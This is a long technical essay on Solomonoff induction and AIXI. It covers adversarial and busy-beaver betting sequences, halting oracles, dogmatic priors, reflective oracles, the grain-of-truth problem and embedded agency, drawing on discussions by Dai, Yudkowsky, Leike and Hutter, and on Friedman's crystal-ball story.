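M's money follows the same formula, so by dominance M always has at least a fixed fraction of hers. *Algorithmic randomness and splitting of supermartingales* (2008) gives the general result that, among all betting strategies whose capital a program can approximate from below, one is the best up to a constant factor. Players in that paper may throw away some of their money each round, which corresponds to the probability M assigns to the sequence ending.

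A constant factor of 2^−100 looks ruinous, but here it amounts to a delay. Take the 100-bit rule that gives the box's actual answer a probability of 66 per cent each time. It multiplies its money by 1.32 per answer, so M reaches any given sum at most 250 answers later. Meanwhile M never drops below about a thousandth of its starting money, because the fair coin, which takes 10 bits, never loses any. (The game does require money that can be divided into very small amounts.)

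In the third game, Dai's, each player calls 0 or 1, winning a dollar if right and losing one if wrong, and players can go into debt. M calls whichever symbol has the higher probability under M. A player who gives 1 a probability of 50.1 per cent effectively risks a five-hundredth of her money in the second game, but in the third she risks a dollar, the same as if she were certain.

### A sequence that defeats every call

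In the sequence Dai designed to defeat M, each bit is the opposite of M's call, so M loses a dollar every round. No program can generate this sequence, but it exists because the earlier bits determine M's call. One reader of the 2011 post suggested that the predictor could detect the trick and then toss a coin or copy the person. Either would require a different rule for turning M's probabilities into calls.

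By log loss, M falls at most about 10 bits behind a fair coin on this sequence, so its probabilities approach one half. The limit also restricts how often they can be far from one half. If M gives the actual bit a probability of ½ − d, its extra loss in that round is

−log₂(½ − d) − 1 = −log₂(1 − 2d).

Since d is never negative here, no later gain can cancel these losses, and their total has to stay within the 10 bits.

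| Probability M gives to the wrong symbol | Extra loss in that round, in bits | Most rounds with at least this probability |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.32 | 4 |
| 60% | 0.32 | 31 |
| 51% | 0.029 | 343 |
| 50.1% | 0.0029 | 3,462 |

A call with probability ½ + d has an expected value of 2d dollars under M's probabilities. The formula limits the sum of these values to less than $7, but M loses a dollar every round, forever.

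If the rules let players sit out a round and paid them one cent for doing so, M would call only when 2d was at least 0.01. That could happen in at most 689 rounds, and M would sit out all the others and collect the cent. Some readers concluded that the third game is unfair because its rules don't let players admit that they don't know. Dai answered that the same restriction sometimes exists in real life.

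The person can easily do better than M, but only by roughly breaking even. If one player always calls 0 and another always calls 1, their winnings add up to zero, so at any moment at least one of them is not in debt. But M never gives the actual bit a probability above one half, so it gives the first n bits a probability of at most 2^−n. The sequence is therefore random in Martin-Löf's sense, like omega, and every computable player's average winnings on it shrink to zero.

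M's calls are much safer when some program can guess the bits well. M loses at least one bit on every wrong call, so it can't make more wrong calls than it loses bits. Suppose a program guesses the next bit and is wrong 1 per cent of the time. Another program can give each of those guesses a probability of 99 per cent, and it loses 0.081 bits per round on average. In the long run M's average loss is no higher, so at most 8.1 per cent of its calls are wrong.

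| Wrong guesses by the best computable guesser | Limit on M's wrong calls in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 8.1% |
| 5% | 28.6% |
| 10% | 46.9% |
| 50% | 100% |

These limits hold on every sequence, computable or not, including the halting box's answers, and the adversarial sequence reaches the last of them. If people ask the box about all programs of up to 20 bits, from shortest to longest, M loses at most about 530 bits and so makes at most 530 wrong calls. If M won a dollar for each right call and lost a dollar for each wrong one, it would finish at least $2,096,091 ahead.

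### Is the adversary too unlikely to matter?

Yudkowsky had already given a version of the adversarial example in June 2009, with doors that hide either a lady or a tiger. If the world always puts the tiger behind the door you are about to open, almost any other way of choosing will beat yours, including always taking the door on the right. He didn't think this counted against M, because such a world contains an adversary strictly more intelligent than the player, and he expected good predictions to lead to good decisions in ordinary worlds.

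Every deterministic guesser has a sequence that defeats it in this way. If the guesser is a program, that sequence is computable, because we can generate it by running the program and reversing its calls. If the code to do this is 1,050 bits long, M makes at most 1,050 wrong calls on the sequence, while the program is wrong every time. M therefore does well in the worlds that defeat a computable person, and only an uncomputable world can defeat M in this way.

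For computable sources, Yudkowsky's expectation is a theorem. Dai cited a paper by Hutter that compares M's number of wrong guesses with that of a predictor that knows the source's true probabilities. If that predictor's expected number of wrong guesses is finite, so is M's.

The 2011 post objected that this reply is not enough once we allow uncomputable worlds, because calling the adversarial ones rare requires a way to weigh all worlds against each other. The sequence looks rare if we assume the world behaves like a fair coin, which would oppose M's first 100 calls with probability 2^−100. A general answer would need a prior over all of mathematics, and the post's writer knew of none. Dai's argument about the smallest number with a tiny probability suggests that any such prior would itself leave out something simple.

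I find the objection correct as a point about proof, though it doesn't make the adversary any more plausible.

The third game requires a world that reacts to M's own predictions, but the aliens' box only answers questions about programs.

### Choosing at random

A player can defend herself against the adversary by making her calls unpredictable. The simplest way is to call each symbol with the probability that M gives it. The adversary may know those probabilities but must choose the bit without seeing the random draw. On the sequence above, the expected loss is then 2d dollars per round, which totals less than $7 over the endless game.

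In other settings, this rule wins less money than it could. If a biased coin lands on 1 three times out of four, always calling 1 wins an average of 50 cents per toss, while calling 1 only three quarters of the time wins 25 cents.

In the comments on the 2011 post, Christiano proposed a better method, known as multiplicative weights. Every computable strategy starts with a weight, as in M. After each round, the player multiplies the weight of every strategy that made the wrong call by a number slightly below one. She then picks a strategy at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and makes the call it recommends. Christiano claimed that her expected winnings would stay within a constant of the best computable strategy's winnings.

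The claim is too strong. *A math problem I'm trying to figure out now*, a follow-up to the 2011 post, asked whether any method could satisfy it. One commenter suggested that every method would fail on a random walk, but then began to doubt the argument. Counting short sequences is enough to prove that no method can satisfy the claim.

Over the 16 sequences of four bits, any player, random or not, breaks even on average, because each call she makes is right on half of the possible continuations. The better of "always 0" and "always 1" wins $4 on two of the sequences, $2 on eight and nothing on six, an average of $1.50. So on at least one sequence, the player finishes $1.50 or more behind one of these two strategies. For n bits the gap is about 0.8√n dollars, so it eventually exceeds any constant. It is $80 for 10,000 rounds and $800 for a million.

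Multiplicative weights has a weaker guarantee, which the follow-up's writer explained in the comments. The player falls behind any given strategy by at most a small amount per round plus a fixed amount, and the fixed amount grows as the per-round amount shrinks. The standard calculation gives these figures for a strategy with a starting weight of 2^−20.

| Weight kept after a wrong call | Limit on the loss per round | Limit on the one-off loss |
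|---|---|---|
| 67% | 10 cents | $69 |
| 96% | 1 cent | $693 |
| 99.6% | 0.1 cents | $6,931 |

If the player knows the number of rounds, she can choose the best row in advance. Her expected shortfall against this strategy is then at most about $527 over 10,000 rounds and $5,265 over a million. This bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average per round shrinks toward zero. On the adversarial sequence, M's average shortfall stays at a dollar per round.

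*Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader* describes a related method for an infinite list of experts, each with a penalty for complexity. The method adds random noise to the experts' past losses and follows whichever expert then looks best. The noise is needed even when everything is computable. In the paper's example, one expert's losses are 0, 1, 0, 1, … and the other's are ½, 0, 1, 0, 1, …. A player who always follows the expert with the lower total so far picks the wrong one every time after the first round, although each expert is wrong only about half the time.

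Choosing at random seems to make the player harder to compute than M. M belongs to the class of semimeasures it dominates, because a program can approximate it from below. The follow-up does not establish the same for multiplicative weights over strategies that can be approximated from below, and suggests that the resulting player can probably be approximated only by estimates that rise and fall. The guarantee also requires that each call affect only that round's payoff.

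### The busy beaver bet

Yudkowsky asked Dai for a more natural case, one without a superior intelligence working against the player. On 12 June 2009, Dai answered with a sequence made from busy beaver numbers. It has BB(1) ones and then a zero, BB(2) ones and a zero, BB(4) ones and a zero, and continues with the number in brackets doubling each time.

In each round the player bets on 0 or on 1. A bet on 0 pays one unit if the next symbol is 0 and nothing otherwise. A bet on 1 always pays 2^−100 units. Betting on 0 is therefore better only when the probability of a 0 is above 2^−100, or about one in 10^30.

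The first three stages contain 1, 6 and 107 ones, and someone who knew those numbers could collect $3. The fourth stage contains BB(8) ones, which is more than the tower of exponents that bounds BB(6). Betting on 0 throughout that stage wins exactly $1, while betting on 1 throughout wins BB(8)/2^100 dollars. BB(8) is so large that dividing it by 2^100 hardly matters. Each later stage is longer still, and nobody can predict where the zeros fall in these long stages. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, the post under which Dai first raised such a sequence, Yudkowsky guessed that even an endlessly growing civilisation might never agree on a busy beaver number beyond BB(15) or BB(20). A person who knows how the sequence is built should therefore bet on 1 every time after the first few stages.

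M doesn't do this. Once a stage has ended, many programs print the history so far and then put the next 0 at a round that is easy to describe. If the last stage had B ones, for example, the next 0 might come after 2B ones, or 2B + 1, or 3B² + 4. If a program needs fewer than 100 extra bits to specify a round, M gives a 0 there a probability of roughly 2^−100 or more, and it bets on 0. The real position is another busy beaver number, and in later stages describing it takes far more than 100 extra bits. So M's bets on 0 all fail, and when the 0 arrives, M is betting on 1.

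(M might win the prize at the end of the BB(8) stage. An eight-state machine takes only about 81 bits to write down, so the right round may be simple enough for M to try. A 16-state machine takes about 193.)

### How much does M lose?

Each failed bet costs M the 2^−100 dollars that a bet on 1 would have paid. There are fewer than 2^100 programs shorter than 100 bits, so by Dai's rule M makes fewer than 2^100 such bets in a stage. Its total loss in that stage is therefore less than $1. The actual loss could be somewhat higher, because the rule only approximates M's probabilities.

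The loss is also not negligibly small in every stage. If the code for "k times the last number" takes 30 bits, that leaves 70 bits for k. M then bets on 0 at about 2^70 multiples of B and loses roughly a billionth of a dollar. The stages never end, so the total loss has no limit. In this sense, Dai could say that M does infinitely worse than the person. But M's winnings approach 100 per cent of the person's. Reaching the end of the fourth stage would take at least BB(8) rounds, so no real player would lose more than about a dollar this way.

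At first this seems to contradict the limit on regret, since M's mixture includes any computable forecasts the person could make. She could use the fact that the number of ones in a stage is the running time of some halting machine with the right number of states. After k ones, she runs all the machines of that size for k steps. If none halts at exactly step k, the next symbol can't be 0. If one does, she gives 0 a tiny probability. In later stages those probabilities stay below 2^−100, so she always bets on 1.

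M loses a few bits relative to her in each stage by expecting a 0 at simple rounds, and over endless stages it has to win them back. It can do so when the 0 arrives. For example, if M gives that 0 a probability a thousand times higher than she does, it gains about 10 bits on her. This gain earns M no money, because both probabilities are below 2^−100 and so both players bet on 1. M can therefore stay within its limit in bits while falling further behind her in dollars.

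Dai anticipated the complaint that M's losses become too rare to matter, and suggested a sequence that grows more slowly. Each stage would have the smallest number of ones that no program of up to 100 bits can pick out, given the history. There are fewer than 2^101 such programs, so no stage is longer than about 2^101 rounds. This removes the enormous waits, but it brings back something close to an adversary, since each number is chosen so that short programs miss it. It also weakens the case for always betting on 1, which now earns at most about $2 a stage, while always betting on 0 earns $1.

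### Does the person start with an unfair advantage?

When the two men returned to the subject in 2010, one reader objected that the person in the bet already knows that the sequence consists of busy beaver numbers, while M has to start from nothing. A person who didn't know might see a long run of ones and declare it a busy beaver number when it was some other huge number with a short description. The reader argued that M would do better when judged over all the worlds that look like this one.

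Dai replied that, by the usual argument for M, it should do about as well as any computable agent, even one that starts with the right answer, because the agent's knowledge is part of its program and only adds to the program's length. That claim holds for computable worlds. Yudkowsky and others had extended it to uncomputable ones, and a single counterexample is enough to refute the extended claim for bets.

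He agreed that it is hard to explain how anyone could come to believe, without being told, that a sequence is made of busy beaver numbers. He compared this to the difficulty of telling a halting oracle from an imposter. He also proposed giving extra weight to the busy beaver hypothesis whenever a growing sequence has no short computable explanation. At first he thought this would surely improve on M across all uncomputable worlds, but withdrew "surely" in the same comment.

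The reader's objection refutes the claim that M's bets match everyone's in every world, but it gives no reason to expect a person with the same evidence to bet better than M.

### Probabilities that nobody can calculate

Dai described the belief of the person in the busy beaver bet with a formula in which the probability that symbol number i is a 1 equals the i-th symbol of the busy beaver sequence. She can't evaluate the formula to get the probability of a 0, but she can prove that always betting on 1 earns more than always betting on 0.

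In his first, simpler example of this kind, someone believes the next symbol is 0 with probability 1/BB(100), and a correct bet on 0 pays BB(101) dollars. The expected payoff is BB(101)/BB(100) dollars. BB(101) is larger than BB(100), so the bet is worth more than a guaranteed dollar, and we can prove this without knowing either number.

M would accept this bet too. Because the mixture includes the fair coin, M gives either next symbol a probability of at least 2^−1,000,011 after a million observations. Multiplying that probability by BB(101) still gives an enormous sum. The example shows how a person can reason with such probabilities, but only a bet like the busy beaver bet would make M choose differently.

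Yudkowsky asked whether Dai wanted to admit probability assignments that were computable but inconsistent. Abram Demski, another member of the mailing list, suggested that "incompletely specified" was a better description, since a logical system can prove only some of the facts about these assignments. Dai agreed that proofs would often be unavailable, so a person might be unable to prove that either of two options was better. Choosing between them would require a theory of uncertainty about mathematics, which Dai didn't have.

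A week later he noted a similarity to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites its own strategy whenever it can prove the change is an improvement. Dai thought a machine should also look for changes that were only likely to be improvements, as people do.

Dai also claimed, in 2009 and again in 2010, that symbols could improve predictions as well as bets. A person predicting the omega printer could write that the probability of a 1 is "the next digit of omega". If a judge with a halting oracle scored that statement, the person would lose no bits, while M would lose about one bit per digit. Dai argued that the proof of M's optimality works only because it requires predictions to be written in ordinary numerals.

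The proof needs a limit on what counts as a prediction, but the limit is reasonable. The person who writes "the next digit of omega" still can't say whether to expect a 0 or a 1, and she couldn't use her statement to set odds or call a symbol in the third game. All the information in her score comes from the judge's oracle. If we accepted such statements, we could build a mixture of all the consistent predictors the notation can express, and the dominance proof would apply to that mixture instead.

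Yudkowsky conceded part of Dai's argument. He agreed that in a world with uncomputable physics, an agent that held its beliefs as statements in higher-order logic might sometimes make better decisions than one that used M. It would do so by proving that one option was worth more than another, provided its goals also referred to the world through such statements. He did not accept that the agent would predict its observations any better.

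## What changes when the predictor also acts?

In the three games, a player can only predict or bet. In the comments on the 2011 post that compared the games, Dai asked whether an AI with the Solomonoff prior could exploit a halting oracle as well as a human would, if the universe contained one. None of the games captured this question, and another reader suggested changing them so that players could question the oracle before each round.

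One participant thought the human would easily win such games. If the bits were the digits of omega, she could get each digit from the oracle before predicting it, while M would treat the digits as random. But the participant wondered whether the AI might do better if the oracle were a natural part of its environment. It might, because if AIXI asked the oracle the same questions as the human, it would get the same answers, and a short program could turn each answer into a prediction. However, the theory doesn't guarantee that AIXI would ask those questions.

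### Predictions about the actions it takes

Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that reads the agent's actions so far and gives probabilities for the next observation, which includes the reward. The actions are inputs, so no hypothesis has to predict them. Let ν(e‖a) be the probability that a hypothesis ν gives to the observations e when the agent takes the actions a, and let ξ(e‖a) be the mixture's probability. Dominance then becomes

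ξ(e‖a) ≥ w·ν(e‖a).

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) requires this inequality to hold for every sequence of actions. So AIXI's total log loss on its observations is at most log₂(1/w) bits more than that of any computable predictor given the same actions and observations, however AIXI chooses its actions. As with M, this bound holds whatever produces the observations, even a halting oracle.

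Suppose a 50-bit program in the omega game reads each digit off the oracle's answer. If AIXI asks the same questions as the human, it loses at most 50 bits more than this program over the whole game.

The inequality compares predictions only along the actions that AIXI takes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) makes the same distinction for computable environments, where AIXI learns to predict the future reward from its own course of action, but generally not from actions it doesn't take.

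### A box that nobody switches on

Suppose that each day for 1,000 days, AIXI has to say whether a certain program halts, and an examiner who already knows the answer pays it $1 if it is right. Without help, AIXI is right 60 per cent of the time. The aliens charge $10 to switch on a box, and after that its answers are free. AIXI has two hypotheses: either the box works and is always right, or it is a dud that stays dark. One question on the first day would show which is true.

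A working box is worth 40 cents a day, or $400 over the whole job. If AIXI assigns probability p to the box working, switching it on has an expected gain of 400p − 10 dollars, so AIXI switches it on only if p is above 2.5 per cent. The table shows how the decision changes as the program for a working box gets longer relative to the program for a dud.

| Extra bits for "the box works" | Probability that it works | Expected gain from switching it on | AIXI's average earnings if it does work |
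|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $190.00 | $990 |
| 3 | 11.1% | $34.44 | $990 |
| 5 | 3.0% | $2.12 | $990 |
| 6 | 1.5% | −$3.85 | $600 |
| 10 | 0.1% | −$9.61 | $600 |

AIXI stops asking somewhere between five and six bits. After that, its probabilities don't change, because both hypotheses make the same predictions for days when the box is off. It also has less and less reason to ask as the remaining days run out.

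A person who gave the box a 10 per cent chance would pay the $10 and, if it worked, finish $390 ahead. Yet on the observations that AIXI receives, her forecasts could be identical to AIXI's. Its regret relative to her would then be zero bits. The same calculation applies to consulting the human forecaster, if a consultation costs something and AIXI starts out doubtful that she is any good. (If other people use the box where AIXI can see the answers, it learns from them without having to ask.)

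Not asking is reasonable by AIXI's own weights, under which 64 out of 65 boxes of the six-bit kind are duds. An agent that paid to try them all would lose an average of $3.85 per box. AIXI's calculation also includes the value of what it would learn from the first question. A longer job would justify testing less probable hypotheses, and over a million days AIXI would still ask at 15 extra bits. But agents like AIXI usually discount later rewards so that their sum is finite, and then, at any given price, some hypotheses are too improbable to be worth testing.

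As a pure predictor, M receives the next symbol whatever it predicted, so it can score every predictor in the mixture, including those it ignored. An agent observes only the result of the action it chose. Suppose that in one world, accepting the box on the first day leads to the highest reward forever and refusing it leads to no reward forever, while in another world the reverse is true. Both worlds are computable. Whichever choice AIXI makes, it gets no reward in one of them, where a policy that makes the other choice gets the highest reward forever. No agent can earn nearly as much reward as every computable policy in every computable world, so the guarantee for predictions has no counterpart for rewards.

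### Priors that rule out exploration

The choice of universal machine has little effect on M because it changes the limit on total loss only by a constant, but Leike and Hutter proved that it can greatly affect AIXI.

Leike and Hutter construct a prior around any computable policy, such as "never touch the box", with rewards between 0 and 1. They start with an ordinary mixture ξ and add a hostile environment that makes exactly the same predictions as ξ as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever breaks the policy, the hostile environment gives zero reward forever, which they call going to hell. The new mixture gives weight ½ to the hostile environment and ε/2 to ξ, where ε is positive but as small as we like. Every environment with positive weight in ξ still has positive weight, so the new mixture, which they call the dogmatic prior, is a legitimate universal prior.

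Let ε be 1 per cent. While AIXI leaves the box alone, the two parts of the mixture predict equally well, so the hostile environment keeps 1/1.01, or 99 per cent, of the total weight. Touching the box would yield nothing in that environment and at most 1 in the others, so touching it has an expected value of at most 0.0099. As long as AIXI expects more than 0.01 from leaving the box alone, it will do so and never discover that the threat was empty.

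As a predictor, this mixture is nearly as good as the one it came from. It assigns any observations at least 0.5 per cent of the probability that ξ assigns them, so its total loss is at most 8 bits higher, whatever the agent does. But the same change of prior can make an agent miss almost all the reward it could have had.

Leike and Hutter give other examples. When an agent chooses repeatedly between slot machines, a dogmatic prior can keep it playing any machine that pays something. When the task is to predict bits for a reward, such a prior can make AIXI imitate a policy that gets only a third of them right, which is worse than tossing a coin. AIXI does succeed at that task if it maximizes only the next reward, because the threat of a bad future then doesn't affect its choices.

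They also built an indifference prior for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. Every program for the universal machine begins with m extra bits, one for each step, and a 1 swaps the agent's two options at that step. All strings of m bits have equal weight, so accepting the box and refusing it look equally good to AIXI, and its choice depends on how it breaks ties. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds a third case, a prior that stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length, from taking any action.

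Leike and Hutter agree that such machines are unnatural choices, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to find one by treating the machines' ability to imitate one another as a random process and looking for the distribution on which it settles, but no such distribution exists. Requiring short translations between the chosen machine and some reference machine would not exclude a dogmatic machine with a simple policy. The dogmatic machine needs only about 7 bits to imitate the original when ε is 1 per cent, and a policy as simple as "never touch the box" keeps the translation in the other direction short too. The reference machine would also need its own justification.

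### What optimality is left

AIXI was supposed to be optimal in several senses, but most of them are weak. One is Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy, even one that never does anything, has this property when the class of environments includes all computable ones. If two policies ever differ, some environment rewards the first at that point and punishes the second, so neither can beat the other everywhere.

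AIXI also gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments with universal weights. But it gets that score only if the measure and the agent use the same weights. An AIXI with a suitably dogmatic prior comes arbitrarily close to the lowest score on a version of the measure with different weights.

Asymptotic optimality doesn't depend on the machine in this way. It requires an agent's expected future reward to approach that of the best policy for the environment it is in. No agent can achieve this at every late step in every computable environment, but an agent can make the average shortfall over time go to zero. An agent called BayesExp does this by adding periods of exploration to the Bayesian policy, while AIXI does not achieve it.

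A serious drawback is that BayesExp has to try actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Leike and Hutter add that an agent can satisfy the criterion by falling into a trap, where every action brings almost no reward and so any action is close to optimal.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, use Thompson sampling instead. The agent picks one hypothesis at random, with a probability equal to its current weight, acts for a while as though it were true, and then picks again. In the six-bit case from the table, an agent that picked every day would have a 1 in 65 chance each day of acting on "the box works". It would take 65 days on average to switch the box on, with about a 1 per cent chance of still not having done so after 300 days. If the box didn't work, the agent would lose $10 once. By AIXI's weights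 this is a bad plan, but it ensures that the agent eventually tries the box.

The theorem behind Thompson sampling requires the true environment to be in the agent's class. An environment containing a black box meets this requirement if the box has a length limit on its questions, but not otherwise.

### Another AIXI in the box

Suppose the sealed box contains a second AIXI, which plays a game against the first. No program can compute AIXI's choices in general, so the first AIXI has no hypothesis that describes its opponent. The regret limit still applies, so the first AIXI will predict the second's moves about as well as any computable predictor could, but the theorem that its predictions converge to the truth does not apply. Enlarging the class of hypotheses to include AIXI seems futile, because an agent that reasons over the larger class is usually too powerful to belong to it.

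The same difficulty arises in game theory. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who know the rules of an endlessly repeated game but not each other's strategies. Each player starts with a prior over the others' strategies, updates it during play, and chooses a best reply. Play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, if each prior gives positive weight to the strategies the others actually use. Kalai and Lehrer called this condition a "grain of truth". The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best replies of players who believe their opponents' strategies come from that class.

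Small classes with this property are easy to find. One example, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the class of strategies that cooperate until a given round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best reply to any mixture of these strategies is also in the class. But if we add tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, some best replies fall outside the class. Several impossibility results suggested that no large class could have this property.

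Leike and colleagues solved the problem with reflective oracles, the devices that Kusum later used for prediction. A question names a program, an input and a number p, and asks whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly p, when it may answer at random. (It also has some freedom when the program might never output anything.)

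A program can query an oracle about whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 than 0, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any definite answer would be false. If the oracle instead returns yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case.

An agent can use the same device to choose an action. Suppose accepting the box is worth 0.7 to the agent and refusing is worth 0.4. A program can output 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.4 + 1)/2, or 0.65. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above ½, and accepts if the answer is yes. If the two actions were worth the same, the probability would be exactly ½, and either answer from the oracle would be equally good for the agent.

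With such an oracle, programs can compute both the mixture over their own class and the best policy for that mixture. A second agent of the same kind is therefore one of the first agent's ordinary hypotheses and has positive weight. The class also includes every computable policy. Leike and colleagues proved that improving estimates can converge to such an oracle, so the construction is less uncomputable than it looks.

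### Why the halting box stays outside

The repair works for a second AIXI but not for the aliens' box, because a reflective oracle can't serve as a halting oracle. Leike and colleagues proved this by contradiction. Suppose a series of estimates converges to a reflective oracle, and some program could use that oracle to solve the halting problem. The program could then calculate the limit of the estimates to any accuracy, and so calculate the oracle's answer to a question without asking it. We could write a second program that calculates the oracle's answer about the second program's own output and does the opposite. This program would always produce the same output, so the oracle would have to give a definite and correct answer, but the program would make that answer false. Random answers prevented the contradiction before, but they can't here because the program calculates the answer instead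 of asking for it.

### When the players don't know the game

A grain of truth isn't enough for players to reach an equilibrium if they also have to learn the rules. Leike and colleagues give an example with matching pennies, in which one player wins when two coins match and the other wins when they differ. With suitable dogmatic priors, the first player keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads. Each could win every round by exploiting the other's pattern, but each expects disaster if it changes its own. So the first player wins two rounds in three forever, and the second wins one in three. Players who use Thompson sampling do approach an equilibrium in any computable game.

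In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found that the 2016 paper had not correctly stated and proved a full solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, because it concentrated on unknown games and Thompson sampling. Leike and Taylor co-wrote both papers. The new paper proves that Bayesian players converge in known repeated games, and it extends the oracles beyond two possible symbols.

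### An agent inside the world it predicts

Even with a second agent on its list, AIXI treats its own actions as inputs from outside the world. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to a person playing a video game, who presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him. In an online debate about such agents, one critic argued that an agent like this wouldn't pay a penny to stop a cosmic ray from corrupting its code because, although it could observe the code, it would assume that it would keep choosing as before.

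The most direct change is to apply M to the whole history of alternating actions and observations, so that the hypotheses have to predict the actions too. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. It treats its own choices as evidence about the world. Suppose it has two equally likely hypotheses. In the first, the box works and the agent accepts it with probability 90 per cent. In the second, the box is a dud and the agent accepts it with probability 10 per cent. When joint AIXI considers accepting, the probability it assigns to the box working rises from 50 to 90 per cent. Ordinary AIXI would keep it at 50 per cent.

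Wyeth and Hutter tested joint AIXI on one of the simplest possible worlds, where each observation repeats the action just taken. They proved that for some infinite sequences of actions, its predictions never converge to this rule. The proof reuses the doubled sequence on which M fails without normalisation, taking the first bit of each pair as the action and the second as the observation. On this sequence, joint AIXI's total loss on the observations grows without limit. Ordinary AIXI's total loss is at most the length of a program that copies the action, because that program has zero loss.

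Normalising M also helps here. Wyeth and Hutter proved that normalised M learns any deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions, as long as the observations never end. But Bauwens and Kuznetsov's later result about bits that repeat the previous bit applies directly to the copying world, so no fixed limit on total loss can hold for all action sequences. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether normalisation is enough when the environment involves chance.

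The negative result is about the worst possible actions. AIXI's own choices are harder to compute than anything in its mixture, which makes it difficult to prove anything useful about them, so the result assumes that an adversary chooses the actions instead. Joint AIXI might never choose the action sequences that defeat it, and nobody has shown whether it would behave well in reasonable environments.

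Wyeth and Hutter consider AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent approach to the problem, since its own actions are no harder to compute than its hypotheses and it has no reason to treat them as hostile. Their main reservation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would handle self-improvement. *Embedded Agency* (2019) also warned that agents built on reflective oracles have major limitations.

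Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, took this approach further in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). Their agents put a Solomonoff prior on whole universes that include the agent itself, and predict their own actions along with everything else. If an agent's program takes a million bits, describing a universe with two copies of it takes little more than a million, while describing one with two unrelated agents of that size takes two million. The prior therefore favours universes in which other agents resemble this one. When two copies play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each expects the other to choose as it does, and both cooperate. In classical game theory, both should defect because neither player's choice can affect the other's.

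Meulemans and colleagues proved that such agents learn to predict each other and approach a kind of equilibrium that allows for this resemblance. The proof requires the agents' class of universes to include the true one. With a reflective oracle, the class can include a universe that contains several of these agents. But if the oracle can be approximated by successively better estimates, the class still can't include a universe with the aliens' halting box.

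## Can it believe that the box is an oracle?

A person who watches the aliens' box pass every test may come to believe that it is a halting oracle. M can predict most of the same answers, but it gives that hypothesis no weight. The writer who invented the sheet of digits fell back on this difference in the 2011 discussion. Every digit on the sheet is either right or wrong, including those nobody will ever check. If they are all right, the writer argued, people who trust the sheet hold a more accurate belief than M does, even if they can't easily use that belief to win bets.

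Another participant preferred to think of M as having beliefs only about future observations, not about the outside world. The definition of M fits this view, since it assigns a probability to every string of observations and contains no term for the box or its workings. The writer still found it more natural to think of M as having beliefs about the world, but saw no practical way to derive different predictions from the two views.

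### Programs that reason about oracles

A third participant pointed out that the programs in M can reason with any logical theory, including a theory of halting oracles. For example, a program could take as an axiom that the box answers "stops" exactly when the program it is asked about stops. For each question, it would spend a million steps searching for a proof, in some standard system of mathematics, that the program stops or that it doesn't. If it found one, it would give the matching answer a probability of 99 per cent. Otherwise it would predict from the frequencies of the box's answers so far. This is an ordinary computable predictor, so it has a positive weight in M.

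We can change the axiom so that the box answers "stops" exactly when a program stops within N steps. In a million steps the predictor can find only finitely many proofs, so we can choose an N larger than the running time of every program it could prove to stop. The old and new versions then make the same predictions forever, so no observation can separate them, although one axiom describes an oracle and the other a machine with a time limit. The version with the limit probably has less weight, because it needs extra code to specify N. The code would also run the same way if we replaced the words of the axiom with meaningless symbols.

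A program's code determines its output but not what its symbols refer to. If this predictor came to dominate the mixture, we could describe M as believing in the oracle or as relying on a rule that works, and M's probabilities would fit both descriptions.

M still lacks a hypothesis that gives the oracle's answer to every question. The person lacks one too, since she can't work out the answers. Her belief is the probability she assigns to the sentence "The box is right about every program", whereas M assigns probabilities only to strings of observations.

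### Friedman's crystal ball

Long before Dai told his story, logicians had asked whether anyone could have good reason to believe such a sentence. Martin Davis, a pioneer of computability theory, wrote in a 1958 book that we could hardly rule out someday being presented with a device that computes an uncomputable function. Ord (2004) quoted the passage in *reply to Toby Ord re hypercomputation*, a post to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list during a debate that Dai later cited.

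*Crystal Ball Theory* (Friedman, 2004), a story by the logician Harvey Friedman, had helped start that debate. In it, people find a crystal ball in the Nevada desert with a keyboard and a message from "Hyperaliens". They can type in any Turing machine with at most 100 instructions, and within moments the ball shows whether the machine halts on a blank tape. The makers guarantee the first 1,000 answers. Any attempt to break the ball's lead shield destroys the contents.

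The ball is much more modest than Dai's box because, with its limit of 100 instructions, a finite table could hold all its answers. Davis (2004), in *Harvey Friedman's "hyperaliens"*, noted that the ball avoids the conceptual problems of uncomputable devices. Taranovsky (2004), in *On Hypercomputation*, thought that people could verify such a bounded device. To verify a full oracle, they would have to rule out a breakdown on inputs longer than the number of atoms in the universe.

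Davis believed he could write a machine of about 100 instructions that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. He also questioned whether anyone would accept the ball's display of "does not halt" as a proof of the conjecture. Friedman held that experiments on the ball could make its verdict better supported than any knowledge in science and engineering outside mathematics.

In Chow (2004), *Re: Harvey Friedman's "hyperaliens"*, the mathematician Timothy Chow replied by imagining a second group of aliens. They warn that the first group are charlatans who have monitored human mathematics and built into the ball every answer people can check. The second group recommends its own product, an ordinary computer 10^100 times more powerful than ours. Chow saw no real difference between believing one group and believing the other.

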